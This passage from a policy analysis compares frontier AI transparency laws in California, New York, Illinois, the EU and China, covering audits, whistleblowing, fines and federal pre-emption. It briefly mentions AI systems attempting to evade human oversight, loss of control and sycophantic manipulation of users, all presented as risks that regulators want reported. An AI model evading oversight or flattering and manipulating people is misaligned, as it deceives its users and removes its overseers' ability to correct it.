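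California's special whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. "Illusion" is too strong, because the state's general whistleblower law still protects other employees. But that law protects people who report a violation, so it may not cover an engineer who reports a serious danger that breaks no law.

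SB 53 also protects employees only when they disclose information to certain people. These include the attorney general, federal authorities, superiors and certain colleagues, but not journalists or independent evaluators. The evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI will therefore depend partly on unprotected conversations with staff, and OpenAI's disputed dismissals in October may make staff more careful about talking to them.

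### New York, Illinois and Europe

The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's definitions, so it leaves out the same dangers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The earlier version barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, which Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised, but the final text contains no such ban.

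New York is stricter than California in other ways. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks, and a new state office must approve any alternative schedule for reports on internal use. The office can also write rules and consider further publication requirements, so New York could demand better summaries without passing another law. Large developers must register with the office and pay its costs. But New York's act includes no whistleblower protections, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out.

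Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits, which large developers must commission every year from 2028. The law has rules on auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, developers must also provide the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format. This should make companies easier to compare.

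An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer complied with the law's framework requirements, not whether its model is safe. If a developer writes in its framework that it "may consider" pausing development, it can pass that part of the audit without ever pausing. The audits will be most useful when developers have made specific promises.

The European Union's AI Act covers more models than California's law because it presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, poses a "systemic risk". Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Under the Code, they give a full model report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. European officials may therefore see far more than Californian ones, but European voters may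 learn more from the reports that developers publish for California.

The Code names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is closer to sycophancy than anything in the American laws. But it concerns the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, so a chatbot that merely flatters its users may not qualify.

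| Law | Public evidence | Confidential evidence | External check | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Framework and a report at release | Internal-use summaries, and incidents within 15 days | None required | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, plus a list of registered developers | Internal-use summaries, and incidents within 72 hours | None required | Up to $1 million at first, then up to $3 million per violation |
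| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Framework and a report with machine-readable summaries | Internal-use summaries, and incidents within 72 hours | Annual audit from 2028 | Lawsuit by the attorney general |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summaries where necessary | Full model report, and incidents within 2 to 15 days | Outside evaluators in most cases | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

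The details for Illinois come partly from the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) and from Wilson Sonsini, a law firm. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), published before the governor signed the bill, said that the transparency reports, like the audits, would not start until 2028.

China also relies on disclosure to the state. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering certain services to the public. The rules don't make companies publish tests of dangerous capabilities, which may partly explain why SemiAnalysis found so few.

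The White House document of September 2026 is voluntary, so it gives the public no right to see what a company's external auditor or evaluator finds.

### Can California enforce its law?

Only California's attorney general can seek the fines. The maximum fine, $1 million, is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that can be fined and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion. The money alone won't deter a large developer, but a lawsuit could also damage its reputation and force it to produce documents.

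The law's strongest provision requires each large developer to follow its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also act on its own over long periods, but it acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

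The dispute shows the value and the weakness of the approach. Before 2026, a watchdog could only complain that a company had broken a promise. Now it can ask a prosecutor to act. But if a company can defend itself by pointing to its own ambiguous wording, its lawyers will want the next version to be more ambiguous.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said that month that it was too soon to judge its effectiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Outsiders still can't judge the confidential disclosures, because the state has not yet produced its first summary of incidents.

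### Objections to mandatory disclosure

Companies object to the cost of complying with several similar state laws, but the reporting itself adds little work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which already publish long system cards. The differences between states are a stronger objection because a company has to track separate deadlines, forms and agencies, although in practice it can work to the shortest deadline. California and New York can also accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal standard, if one is created.

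A more serious worry is that lawyers will write the reports and remove frank admissions and specific commitments, because a company can be fined for a misleading statement or a broken promise. SB 53 exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, which should protect an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong. It doesn't protect a company that fails to keep an ambitious promise, so cautious companies will promise less. The best remedy is for the state to set minimum contents for every framework, which New York's office may be able to do.

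The laws may also discourage testing. SB 53 requires developers to summarise the assessments they carry out under their own frameworks, so a company with an undemanding framework will have less to report. None of the three states specifies which tests developers must run or how much elicitation the tests need. The present laws therefore give developers a reason to test less, which a legal duty to test would counter.

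Companies could also argue that the reports are compelled speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts. In 2024, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle subjects such as hate speech. Courts are more tolerant of laws that require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products. Test scores and incident dates look like such facts, but a judgment that a risk is acceptable looks more like an opinion. A law that required more data and fewer judgments would be easier to defend in court and more useful to readers.

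Supporters of disclosure disagree about how much SB 53 achieves. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues consider it a critical first step and expect lasting effects from early choices about which companies it covers and how detailed their frameworks must be. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that a national law should go further and let agencies set and enforce safety standards. Both views can be right, because the law has made publication more dependable but has left companies to decide how much risk is too much.

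### Washington and Sacramento

The federal government could still override, or pre-empt, the state laws. The Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws in 2025. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump created a task force to challenge state laws that were not "minimally burdensome" and told officials to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Illinois passed its law anyway. But 29 states had enacted AI laws in 2026 by 1 July, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025, so the pressure may have discouraged some.

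In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Mondaq reports that the bill would apply the states' approach to frontier models nationally and pre-empt certain state laws on AI development for three years. A federal law could remove the differences between states and cover companies wherever they operate. But Congress could also adopt the weakest version and prevent states from improving on it.

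According to the Reuters explainer, another federal bill would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. That would address the main gap directly. Senators were also considering a "duty of care" that would require companies to show they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. In mid-November, Newsom was still complaining that the federal government had created no meaningful oversight of AI.

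California has moved closer to the bill that Newsom vetoed. In September he signed two laws that create a framework for independent assessments and a register of AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the further recommendations his administration published on 18 November. Under these, the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident, and the state could order an emergency shutdown. It could also demand information about automated AI research and cap the use of AI systems in designing their own successors.

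These are still proposals, and the legislature may reject or weaken them. If it passed them, outsiders would have a role during Heron's training, and the May break-in would probably have to be reported. None of the headline proposals deals with sycophancy.
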